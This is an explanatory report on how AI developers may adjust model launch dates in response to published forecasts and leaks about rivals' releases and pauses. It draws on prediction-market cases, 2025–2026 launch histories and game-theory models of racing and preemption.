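# How AI Developers Respond to Published Forecasts of Rivals' Releases and Pauses

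## What release forecasts are and why rivals may react to them

A release forecast is a published estimate of when an artificial intelligence developer will make a model available. It may give a date, a range of dates, or the probability of release before a deadline. Related forecasts cover pauses, which are decisions to temporarily stop or slow training or hold back a release. Traders, forecasters and journalists publish these forecasts about all the large developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anyone can read them, including the staff of competing developers.

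Unlike a weather forecast, a release forecast can affect what it predicts. A company that reads that a competitor will launch in March can bring its own launch forward, shorten or lengthen its testing, or reconsider a pause, and the competitor may then adjust in turn. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens. Most of what anyone can say about it comes from economic models of timing and racing, which need checking against what developers have done in public.

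### What counts as a release

A model goes through several stages before most people can use it. The developer first finishes training, which includes pre-training (the model learns general patterns from a large body of data) and later rounds such as reinforcement learning (training that rewards particular results). The developer's staff may then use the model for weeks or months. Later, the developer announces the model, gives access to a limited group of customers or partners, and finally releases it to the public.

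For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these dates were spread over more than two months. According to the rules of a Polymarket betting market, *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), OpenAI disclosed Astra on 1 August and described an internal version of it as its "next major model". On 3 September the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted OpenAI's notice that the model was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days". OpenAI's online list of releases has "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" under 7 October. A forecaster could reasonably have argued that any of these was the release date.

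The distinction between announcing a model and making it publicly available hardly mattered for GPT-5. On the forecasting site Metaculus, H559 (2023) asked *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* and lbiii (2024) asked *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* Both questions resolved to 7 August 2025.

Some models may never reach the last stage, public release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes OpenAI and Anthropic employees who think this may happen to some models their companies have already trained. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Finished training is therefore a weaker sign that a launch is near, and different rivals should care about different stages. A competitor worried about losing subscribers needs the public release date, but one worried about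 the pace of research needs to know when the other company's staff got the model, because it can speed up their work long before customers see it.

Similar model names can also make a forecast hard to judge. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The next day, according to its own list, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. A forecast of "GPT-6.1 by the end of September" would have been correct for Sol but wrong for Astra. A forecast that "OpenAI will pause" would have been just as hard to judge, because OpenAI delayed one release and went ahead with another.

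A forecast therefore has to specify the event, and published questions differ a good deal in how they do it:

| Question | What is enough for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Manifold: a new GPT-5-level model before July 2026 | An official announcement |
| Manifold: GPT-6 before June 2026 | An announcement plus commercial access for at least some users |
| Polymarket: GPT-6 by the end of 2026 | Access for the general public; an open beta or open waiting list will do, a closed beta will not |
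| Kalshi: Mythos before 2027 | Public access outside a closed beta, even if only in an expensive subscription tier |

The wordings come from Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, from Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st*, from the copy of Polymarket's rules in Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?* and from the copy of Kalshi's in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*

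The market on Anthropic's model Mythos is the clearest case of how a question's wording changes what a forecast means. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* recounts that on 27 March 2026 Polymarket opened a market on when the model would be released, after the magazine Fortune had found leaked material in which Anthropic worried that it was too powerful to release immediately. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched two models on 9 June: Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with much tighter access. Polymarket then added a condition that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Traders who had bet on other dates were furious, because Fable was more limited than the model in the leak.

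Kalshi's price for a release before 2027, by contrast, fell. It had stood at 90%, and Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026) recorded 28% on 10 June, the day after the launch. The launch therefore strengthened the case for "yes" on the other platform but apparently undermined it on Kalshi. A rival that had taken the 90% to mean "Anthropic will sell its strongest model to everyone this year" would have planned for the wrong outcome.

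Such changes also happen outside AI. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a trader who lost $35,000 when Polymarket published a note, after trading had begun, on what counted as news of a bitcoin sale. A developer has no money on the contract, but it would still do well to read the rules and any later notes before looking at the price.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) argues that a forecast date for an AI capability means something only if the capability is defined in a way that observers can check. Releases are easier to check than capabilities because a launch is public, though they are still harder to check than they look.

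### Who publishes release forecasts

**Prediction markets** such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if an event happens. As Lance! explains, a contract trading near $0.68 implies a chance of about 68%, give or take the gap between buying and selling prices. In mid-August 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance that the public would have OpenAI's Astra by 31 August at 13%, by 15 September at 40%, by 30 September at 78% and by 31 October at 89%. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives a rough chance of 27% for a release in the first half of September and 38% for the second half. OpenAI began the roll-out on 3 September, a little earlier than the period traders thought most likely.

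Trading in that market had totaled only about $161,000, compared with $8.7 million by 14 August in Kalshi's market on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year. A price in a small market may reflect the opinions of very few people, so a developer should probably give it less weight.

**Question platforms** collect forecasts without the same cash stakes. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 before June at 9%, and OpenAI did not. Metaculus users submit probability distributions over dates. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened there in August 2025. That autumn, the combined estimate of 16 forecasters was 9 March 2027, about six months after GPT-6 Astra actually launched.

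**Analysts** publish estimates and explain their reasons. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a roughly 9% chance that OpenAI would release a "step change" model before the end of 2026, rising to 46% by the end of 2027. A "step change" model must lead on most major benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) for at least four weeks after release. The 9% figure is low partly because Anthropic or Google could release improvements they had been holding back and end OpenAI's lead before the four weeks are over. The estimate therefore depends in part on a guess about when rivals will release their own models.

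**Leaks** reach the public through journalists and accounts on the social network X. On 30 August 新智元's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成！参数高达10万亿* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra might launch the following Thursday, which it did. The article also reported that OpenAI's next model, "Bel", had finished pre-training, but news of that stage gives a rival much less information than a launch date. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* reports that leaks on X usually start with an account named "leo". A larger account named "Chubby" then repeats them to more than 130,000 followers, and writers, investors and executives add theories. At one point people used numerology to guess Astra's release date. Axios notes that the rumours are sometimes wrong.

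Developers also forecast their own releases. OpenAI's promise of access "over the coming days" was one such forecast. Another came in November, when OpenAI said it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December and replace it with GPT-6.2. A developer knows more about its own plans than any outsider, but it also has reasons to want others to believe a particular date.

### How publication can matter

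A forecast can influence a rival most simply by containing information the rival didn't have. A leak may reveal that a competitor has widened its testing. A market price may combine scraps of information that no single reader had put together, though how much it can contain depends on who trades. Kalshi's rules bar people with material non-public information from trading the Mythos contract. If all traders obeyed, the price would reflect only what the public could in principle know, but insiders do not always obey.

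A developer learns nothing from a forecast that repeats what its staff already know. If they think there is a 40% chance that a competitor will launch by mid-September, and a market then shows 40%, the information in the forecast gives them no reason to change their plan. Similarly, ten posts on X that all go back to one leak by "leo" should count as a single piece of evidence. Even a forecast that does add information may change the probability too little to matter. Few companies would move a launch because a probability had gone from 40% to 45%.

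Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* raised a broader form of this doubt in January 2026. Prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, and their prices seemed good, yet the author saw little sign that they had transformed society. He suggested that one possible reason was that probabilities do not matter much. An official who learned that the chance of an event was 20% rather than 40% might change plans only slightly. He was writing about politics, and an AI developer choosing between two launch weeks may be more sensitive to such differences, but nobody has shown this.

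Publishing a forecast can also matter by making a private belief common knowledge. Two developers may each expect the other to launch early without knowing that the other expects the same of them. Once a prominent forecast appears, each knows what the other has probably read and can reason about how the other will respond. This changes what each company expects the other to expect, even though neither has learned anything about the models. The forecast must be widely read to have this effect, and Astral Codex Ten observed that most news outlets still did not cite prediction markets. The AI industry may be an exception because its members closely follow release rumours on X.

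Pressure to react can also come from customers and investors. A customer who reads that a better model is three weeks away may put off signing with the company whose model is on sale now. Some customers do care about such dates. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes a subscriber who planned to cancel over the retirement of GPT-5.6. Investors also watch prediction markets. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that the contract on when Anthropic would first sell shares to the public had drawn $6 million by 28 October. It also quotes Steve Sosnick of the broker Interactive Brokers, who thinks that prediction markets are becoming part of how many investors manage risk. These bets were about a share sale, so they are evidence that investors read forecasts about AI developers,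 but only weak evidence that investors would press a developer over a model's release date.

Officials may push in the opposite direction. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Beaumont reports that technology companies were then under new pressure to answer for the ways people can abuse their models. A forecast of an imminent launch could make a developer's customers impatient and regulators worried at the same time. It is hard to say in general which group would have more influence on the release date.

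### Best response and equilibrium

Two ideas from game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, help work out how a developer might react to a forecast. A developer's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects its rival to do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which each choice is a best response to the others, so no developer could do better by changing its own choice alone.

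Suppose two companies can each launch in March or in May. Both would like until May to finish their work, but each would rather launch in March than launch two months after the other. Each company's best response is therefore to launch in the month it expects the other to choose. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because an earlier date for one company makes an earlier date best for the other. There are two equilibria: both companies launch in March, or both launch in May. Both prefer May, but they can get stuck in March if each fears that the other will launch then.

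This is why a shared belief can matter even when it contains no new information. If a widely read forecast of a March release convinces each company that the other will release early, March becomes the sensible choice for both. But if the companies sell to different customers and neither minds coming second, May is best whatever the rival does, so the forecast doesn't affect either company's release date.

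Real developers have more than two possible launch months, and launching early has its own drawbacks. Suppose developer A will finish its safety testing and other preparation in week 20. It could launch earlier with some of that work unfinished, or later. A then reads a published forecast of when its rival, developer B, will release a competing model. B may have read the forecast too, and may be wondering what A will do. Whether A should change its launch date depends on how much it trusts the forecast, how much it would lose by launching after B, and how much it would risk by launching before week 20.

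## What the record of AI releases shows about reactions to rivals

Several AI launches since January 2025 look like reactions to a rival. Checking this requires knowing what date the developer had planned before the rival acted, and developers seldom publish such dates. But on two occasions in 2025, some of OpenAI's plans became public in advance.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers). On 28 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and added, "we will pull up some releases," in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Three days later, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). Wired claimed that OpenAI had brought the launch forward because of R1,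 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025).

The earlier announcements make this doubtful. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had finished o3-mini and would launch it in a couple of weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* adds that the company had planned to launch by the end of January. OpenAI launched it exactly two weeks after Altman's statement. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule. Wired's sources may have known of an internal plan to launch a few days later, but the publicly expected date didn't change.

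OpenAI also did not rush out the full-size o3. In December, Altman had promised it "shortly after" o3-mini, but it was released on 16 April, two and a half months after o3-mini. Fortune (2025) described the launch as an attempt to retake the lead in reasoning models, this time from Google and Anthropic as well. Within days of o3-mini, OpenAI released deep research, a research agent based on o3. This may have been one of the releases Altman pulled forward, but there is no previously announced date to compare it with.

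The evidence that OpenAI reacted to a rival is stronger for GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Tom Warren of The Verge then reported, in a passage quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, that OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the launch forward because of pressure from competitors. He gave the new date as 9 December, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) confirms that the model came out on 11 December. That was 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out three months after GPT-5.

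OpenAI's executives told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished a working version before the memo.

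That is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. It is weaker evidence about the launch date, because OpenAI could have finished the model in November for its own reasons and still launched it on 11 December, rather than later, because of Google. Simo denied that Google affected the date, Warren's anonymous sources said it did, and neither side has published the original schedule. If Warren was right, the original date was also in December, so the launch moved by three weeks at most.

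In the best-documented reaction to Gemini 3, Altman told OpenAI's staff to put off work on AI agents and advertising. Google's launch therefore slowed some OpenAI products, though it may have sped up another. Altman later judged that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

In both cases OpenAI was responding to a model that was already on sale, not to a forecast of one. Warren added that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. A leak about an unreleased model is a kind of forecast, so this is the most direct testimony available that forecasts can change launch dates, but he gave no example of a leak that had done so.

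### Launches close together in 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. Both companies had scheduled their launches for 10 a.m. Pacific time, but Anthropic released 15 minutes early, according to El Español's *La guerra entre ChatGPT y Claude se agrava* (2026). VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. Anthropic's early launch is the only reported change to either schedule.

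The two companies also had a common reason to launch that week. Both were about to run competing advertisements during Sunday's Super Bowl, and OpenAI's promoted its Codex coding app (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). A company with such an advertisement has a good reason to release a new coding model just before it airs, whatever its rival does. It is harder to explain why both launched in the same hour. One company may have learned the other's schedule, or both may like to launch at 10 in the morning.

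An episode in July comes closer to a reaction to a forecast. OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go on general release that Thursday. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, then posted that Grok 4.5 would be available to the public "tomorrow", which was Wednesday. Asianet Newsable writes that Musk "jumped in" after OpenAI's announcement. That announcement was a forecast of a rival's release, and Musk could read it before he named his own date. However, he attributed the timing to strong feedback from customers in a beta test. Since Grok 4.5 was already in beta, it was probably close to release anyway, so OpenAI's announcement may have moved it by only a few days, or not at all.

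OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra about a month before it began rolling the model out on 3 September, and a leak on 30 August had pointed to that date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If the leak was accurate, OpenAI had chosen its date before Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic could have hurried to launch first after reading the leak, but no one seems to have reported that it did. Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, relays the Financial Times' description of Astra as OpenAI's bid to regain the top position. This is a plausible motive for building Astra, but it explains little about why OpenAI launched it that week.

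The two companies launched on the same day again on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two cheaper GPT-6 models. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presented OpenAI's models as a reply, while *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) treated the launches as a pair. OpenAI could have held finished models ready for Anthropic's announcement, but it can't have built them in a day.

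The nearest parallel from the autumn is a pair of leaks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reported on 2 November that signs of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.5 had surfaced on the same weekend, days after Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place among AI models. The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra was a user's bill that attributed 19.8% of their usage to it, and the evidence for Mythos 5.5 was a name in Anthropic's source code. The timing of such discoveries depends on when outsiders happen to look. If OpenAI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra on customers' accounts, it had probably started work on the model long before Google's launch.

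### How often chance alone produces such pairs

Launches can fall close together even if developers ignore one another. Suppose two developers each make 8 major releases a year, on days chosen at random from 250 working days. Pairing each release by one with each release by the other gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same day. The two developers would therefore release on the same day 64/250 = 0.26 times a year on average, or about once every four years. Five such developers form ten pairs, so they would average about 2.6 same-day pairs of releases a year.

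The number rises quickly if one counts smaller releases or accepts launches a day or two apart:

| Releases per developer per year | Same day, two developers | Same day, five developers | Within two working days, two developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 10 | 5.1 |

Any two busy developers would thus be expected to release models as close together as 1 and 3 September about once a year. The two same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are more surprising. The probability of two or more shared days in a year by chance is only about 3% if each company makes 8 releases, but about 27% if each makes 16. Which figure applies depends on whether releases such as OpenAI's cheaper versions of GPT-6 on 22 September count as major. Observers also noticed this pair of companies because their launches coincided. Among five developers with 8 releases each, the chance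 that at least one of the ten pairs would share two or more days is roughly one in four.

Real launches aren't spread evenly over the year either. OpenAI released nearly all the models mentioned so far on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, though it released o3-mini on a Friday. If every developer kept to those three days, there would be only 150 possible dates a year, and two developers with 8 releases each would share an average of 0.43 release dates a year by chance. Conferences, holidays and big advertising dates narrow the choice further. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to show off new products at about the same time.

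Several developers also released models close together in April 2026. aicentral reports in *A week of new models* that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and that DeepSeek released a preview of V4 the next day. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first newly trained base model since GPT-4.5, while its other recent models had added further training to an existing base. Training a new base model takes longer than a week, so OpenAI can't have started GPT-5.5 in response to the release of Opus 4.7.

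Counting same-day releases can also miss real reactions. If a developer moves its launch from three weeks after a rival's to one week after, it has reacted strongly, but the launches still fall on different days. If developers avoid each other's dates to get more press coverage, they will share fewer release days than chance predicts.

### What would identify an effect

A convincing test needs a forecast that changes for reasons unrelated to what either developer is doing. For example, a wealthy trader might push the market's probability that developer B will launch this month from 30% to 60% on a day with no leaks or announcements. If developer A then tends to launch earlier than planned, but doesn't when the price stays the same, the forecast is probably the cause. Such jumps are more likely in small markets, where it takes less money to move the price, but A also has less reason to take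 those prices seriously.

Polymarket's decision to count any "Mythos-class" model is little evidence of how rivals react to forecasts, because Polymarket made it after the launch, when rivals could try Fable 5 themselves and had little reason to look at the market price. It would have been a more useful case before the launch, since it changed what the market was forecasting without changing Anthropic's plans.

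Even with good jumps in the forecast, there may be too few launches to learn from. Suppose that launches miss their planned dates with a standard deviation of 15 working days, and that a jump in the forecast moves them by 3 days on average. A standard statistical test would need almost 400 launches after a jump, and as many without one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If five developers each had 8 major releases a year, collecting the data would take about 20 years. The researcher would also need every planned date, which only the developers know. A shift of 15 days would be much easier to detect, requiring only about 16 launches in each group.

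Government-imposed delays are another possible source of evidence. If officials hold back developer B for reasons unrelated to developer A, and A then takes longer to launch its own model, A was probably responding to B's new date. The US government held back models from two developers in June 2026. After an export control order of 12 June, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, then restored them around the end of the month after adding safeguards. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 at the government's request because of security concerns. The administration then approved a broad launch after more tests and meetings, according to an Axios report cited by Asianet Newsable.

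These delays reveal little about how OpenAI and Anthropic react to each other, because both companies were restricted and each one's own restrictions are enough to explain its behaviour. If OpenAI had been free to launch while Anthropic's best models were offline, we could have checked whether it slowed down. The restrictions also differed, as Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using while OpenAI had to postpone a new one. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, on 30 June, but nothing indicates that it chose the date because GPT-5.6 was late.

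SpaceXAI could perhaps serve as a comparison, since Asianet Newsable mentions no restriction on Grok 4.5. June was the time to launch if Musk wanted to exploit his rivals' absence, but Grok 4.5 was due out after Anthropic's models were back and one day before GPT-5.6. He may have cared more about OpenAI's launch date than about the gap in the market, or Grok 4.5 may just not have been ready in June. One launch isn't enough evidence to tell which. The same problem applies to the pauses of August and September 2026, when developers slowed down mainly because of incidents with their own models.

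### Whether a launch takes users from rivals

A developer has more reason to react to a rival's launch if it loses customers to that rival. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues studied this with worldwide data on seven AI assistants' mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025. They compared app use in the 30 days before each of 15 major launches, which involved six of the assistants, with use in the 30 days after.

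Total daily users rose around all 15 launches, by 13.7% on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, ChatGPT's user base grew, and when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Claude's grew. Total revenue also rose each time, by 12% on average, though total downloads rose in only half the cases. Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that launches take users from rivals, and concluded that the idea of an "AI war" over a fixed number of customers appears to be wrong.

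They also say the study can't establish cause and effect. Some launches came so close together that the same growth may count towards two of them, and press coverage or seasonal trends could explain part of it. The whole market also roughly tripled over the period, or about 3.5% a month, so steady growth would account for about a quarter of the 13.7%. The launches may explain the rest, or they may have happened to fall in months of unusually fast growth.

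A more basic difficulty is that an app can gain users overall and still lose some to a rival. Suppose ChatGPT would have grown by 15% in a month without a competing launch and in fact grew by 10%. The launch would have reduced its growth by a third. The study doesn't estimate how much apps would have grown without rival launches, but its market share figures suggest that ChatGPT lost some users to rivals while still growing. ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to about 79% even as its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million, and three Gemini launches together gained Google nearly three percentage points.

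A later episode is ambiguous in the same way. In late February 2026, millions of users moved towards Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Daniel McCarthy, a co-author of the study, says in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users stayed basically flat while Anthropic's rose sharply. He takes this as a sign that the market was expanding. But OpenAI was used to rapid growth, so a flat month may mean it lost growth it would otherwise have had.

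Being first may also bring only a narrow technical lead. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it broke a three-way tie with Anthropic and Google on an index that combines ten tests, but only by 60 points to 57. It came second to Google's model on three of the ten tests. Customers who stayed with Google or Anthropic for a few more weeks would have given up little on most tasks.

Business customers may behave differently from the app users in the study, which leaves out company contracts and sales to software developers. Cohen and colleagues note that a large part of Anthropic's revenue seems to come from such deals. A company that signs a year's contract with one supplier may not buy from another until the contract ends, so a supplier that launches a month late could lose far more business there than in the app stores.

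## How a forecast of a rival's date changes the best release date

A supplier that could lose a year's contract to a rival has a reason to launch before it is fully prepared. How much earlier it should launch depends on how much it would lose by launching late or unready. In the earlier example, developer A will be fully ready in week 20 and reads a forecast of when developer B will launch. The numbers below illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of how any real developer behaves.

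### A formula for the release date

Let r be the week when A will be fully ready, F the forecast of B's release date, and m the lead over B that A would like. If A cared only about preparation, it would launch in week r. If it cared only about competition, it would launch in week F − m. Suppose that launching in week t costs A

(t − r)² + k(t − (F − m))²

where k is the weight of competition relative to preparation. Squaring the gaps makes missing a target by four weeks four times as costly as missing it by two.

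At the cheapest date, moving the launch slightly in either direction makes no difference to the cost, so the derivative with respect to t is zero:

2(t − r) + 2k(t − (F − m)) = 0

Solving for t gives A's best response to the forecast:

t = (r + k(F − m)) / (1 + k)

Developer A's best release date is a weighted average of the date it would choose if only preparation mattered and the date it would choose if only competition mattered.

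Suppose r is 20, A cares equally about both (k = 1), and it wants a two-week lead (m = 2). If the forecast puts B's launch in week 12, A would have to launch in week 10 to get its lead, and the formula gives (20 + 10)/2, or week 15. A gives up five weeks of preparation and still launches three weeks after B, but its total cost is 50, compared with 100 if it launched in either week 10 or week 20. If the forecast is week 30, the formula gives (20 + 28)/2, or week 24. A keeps its original date only if the forecast is week 22.

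The slope of this reaction is k/(1 + k). If k is 1, A moves its launch half a week for every week the forecast moves. The slope is one fifth if k is 0.25 and three quarters if k is 3. The two launch dates are strategic complements because the slope is positive.

If B uses the same formula with the same numbers, and each developer correctly expects the other's date, both launch in week 18. Each has given up two weeks of preparation to get ahead of the other, but neither is ahead. If competition is fiercer, with k at 3, both launch in week 14, even less prepared and still with no advantage over each other.

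So far A has planned for B to launch on the forecast date. Suppose A's staff already expect B in week 22 and give a published forecast of week 12 a weight of one quarter. They should then plan for B to launch in week 19.5, and A's best date is week 18.75 rather than week 15. The slope of A's best date with respect to the published forecast falls from one half to one eighth. If the forecast contains only what the staff already know, the slope is zero regardless of how strong the competition is.

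Week 24 is the least convincing of these results because it implies that A would dislike leading by ten weeks instead of two. This could be true if an early launch gave B time to copy A's best features, but many developers would happily launch in week 20 and take the longer lead. If A minds a lead shorter than two weeks but not a longer one, a forecast of week 12 still brings its launch forward to week 15, but forecasts later than week 22 no longer delay it. Forecasting errors then have lopsided effects. If B will really launch in week 22, a forecast that is ten weeks too early leaves A with five fewer weeks to prepare, while one that is ten weeks too late gives it no extra time.

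A developer like this should also consider the whole range of dates in a forecast. Suppose B has a 40% chance of launching in week 12 and a 60% chance of launching in week 30. The average is week 22.8, and the original formula gives week 20.4, which is hardly a change. A developer that minds only being late would launch in about week 17, because launching long before B in one case doesn't make up for launching long after it in the other.

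### Close rivals, safe leaders and developers that wait

In the formula, a forecast of an earlier date for the rival never makes A launch later. Real developers may sometimes ignore such a forecast or launch later in response, depending partly on how far apart the developers are.

Economists have studied this in models of patent races, where the winner takes the whole prize. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) shows that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap between them narrows. A forecast that B is three weeks behind should therefore matter more to A than a forecast that B is a year behind. But A might respond by working harder to improve its model and still launch on the day it had already planned.

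A leader that is far enough ahead may not react at all. In the earlier model from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival. When competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage of the race. A forecast that moves B's launch from month 10 to month 9 gives a safe leader no reason to change its plan.

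A developer that is far behind may react by giving up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, find that even a tiny head start can be enough to keep rivals out of the race when the firm behind cannot leapfrog the leader. An AI developer that reads that a much better model is coming next week might cancel its own and move its staff and computers to the next generation. An earlier date for the rival then leads to a later date for the laggard, so the slope is negative.

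Dropping out makes less sense if the developer that releases second can also benefit. Cohen and colleagues found that the total number of people using AI assistants grew around every major launch they studied, so a late developer may still find plenty of customers. The patent-race models therefore probably exaggerate how readily an AI developer would drop out.

Developers may also want to avoid launching in the same week as a rival so that they don't have to share the press coverage. Suppose A would otherwise launch in week 20 but wants to stay at least three weeks away from B. If B is forecast to launch in week 19, A's nearest acceptable date is week 22. If the forecast is week 21, it is week 18, so a forecast two weeks later makes A launch four weeks earlier. A later forecast has this effect only when it moves past week 20, because A then switches from following B to going ahead of it.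 If the forecast moves from week 18 to week 19, A moves from week 21 to week 22 to keep its distance.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a single model of AI launches can produce a positive slope, a negative slope or none. In their model, two firms each decide whether to launch now or test their AI for one period and launch later. A safe AI earns money, while an unsafe one causes harm that the firm has to pay for. A firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market after the other firm arrives, provided its AI turns out to be safe.

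The simplest case is one in which testing detects every unsafe AI. Suppose that each AI has a 20% chance of being unsafe and that an unsafe one costs the firm five times what a safe one earns in a period. Launching without testing then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If both firms launch now, they share the market and each expects to lose only 0.1. Against this loss, a firm that launches now protects its later market share, which matters if both AIs are safe. Suppose the chance of this is 72%. (It would be 64% if the risks were independent, but similar methods tend to produce similar faults.) If the two periods count equally, the firm's choice depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

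| Share kept by the early firm | Gain from launching now if the rival does too | Gain from launching now if the rival waits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.028 | −0.128 | Wait in either case |
| 70% | 0.044 | −0.056 | Do what the rival does |
| 80% | 0.116 | 0.016 | Launch now in either case |

A forecast of the rival's launch is useful only in the 70% case, where the firm should launch now if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do the same. A rise in the forecast from 50% to 60% would therefore change the firm's decision, even though a larger rise from 20% to 50% would not. Like the earlier choice between March and May, the 70% case has two equilibria, and both firms would do better in the later one.

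In this example, matching the rival's release date is attractive only because the firms then share the expected loss. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm with half the customers pays half as much if its AI is unsafe. That seems reasonable for harm to individual customers, but less so for a single disaster that would cost the firm the same however many customers it had.

Choi and colleagues also find cases where A prefers to let B go first. If testing is not very reliable and the two AIs are so similar that B's launch reveals whether both are safe, A can learn from B's experience without taking the risk itself. A forecast that B will launch early then gives A a reason to wait.

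### Preemption

Preemption means launching early to stop a rival from getting there first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed how preemption affects when two firms adopt a new technology. Suppose both plan to launch in May and the first to launch will win more customers. Either firm could gain by launching in late April instead, so the other considers mid-April, and so on. The undercutting stops at the date when launching first is worth no more than letting the rival launch first and following at the best later time. By then the threat of preemption has eliminated the advantage of being first, so the leader and the follower earn the same.

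Fudenberg and Tirole show that if the gain from preemption is small enough, there can also be an equilibrium in which both firms adopt the technology late, which is better for both. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* describes a related case, in which a firm delays investing because it fears starting a patent race. A forecast that one firm is about to launch could end this mutual delay even if the forecast is wrong, because the other firm can no longer be sure that its rival will wait too.

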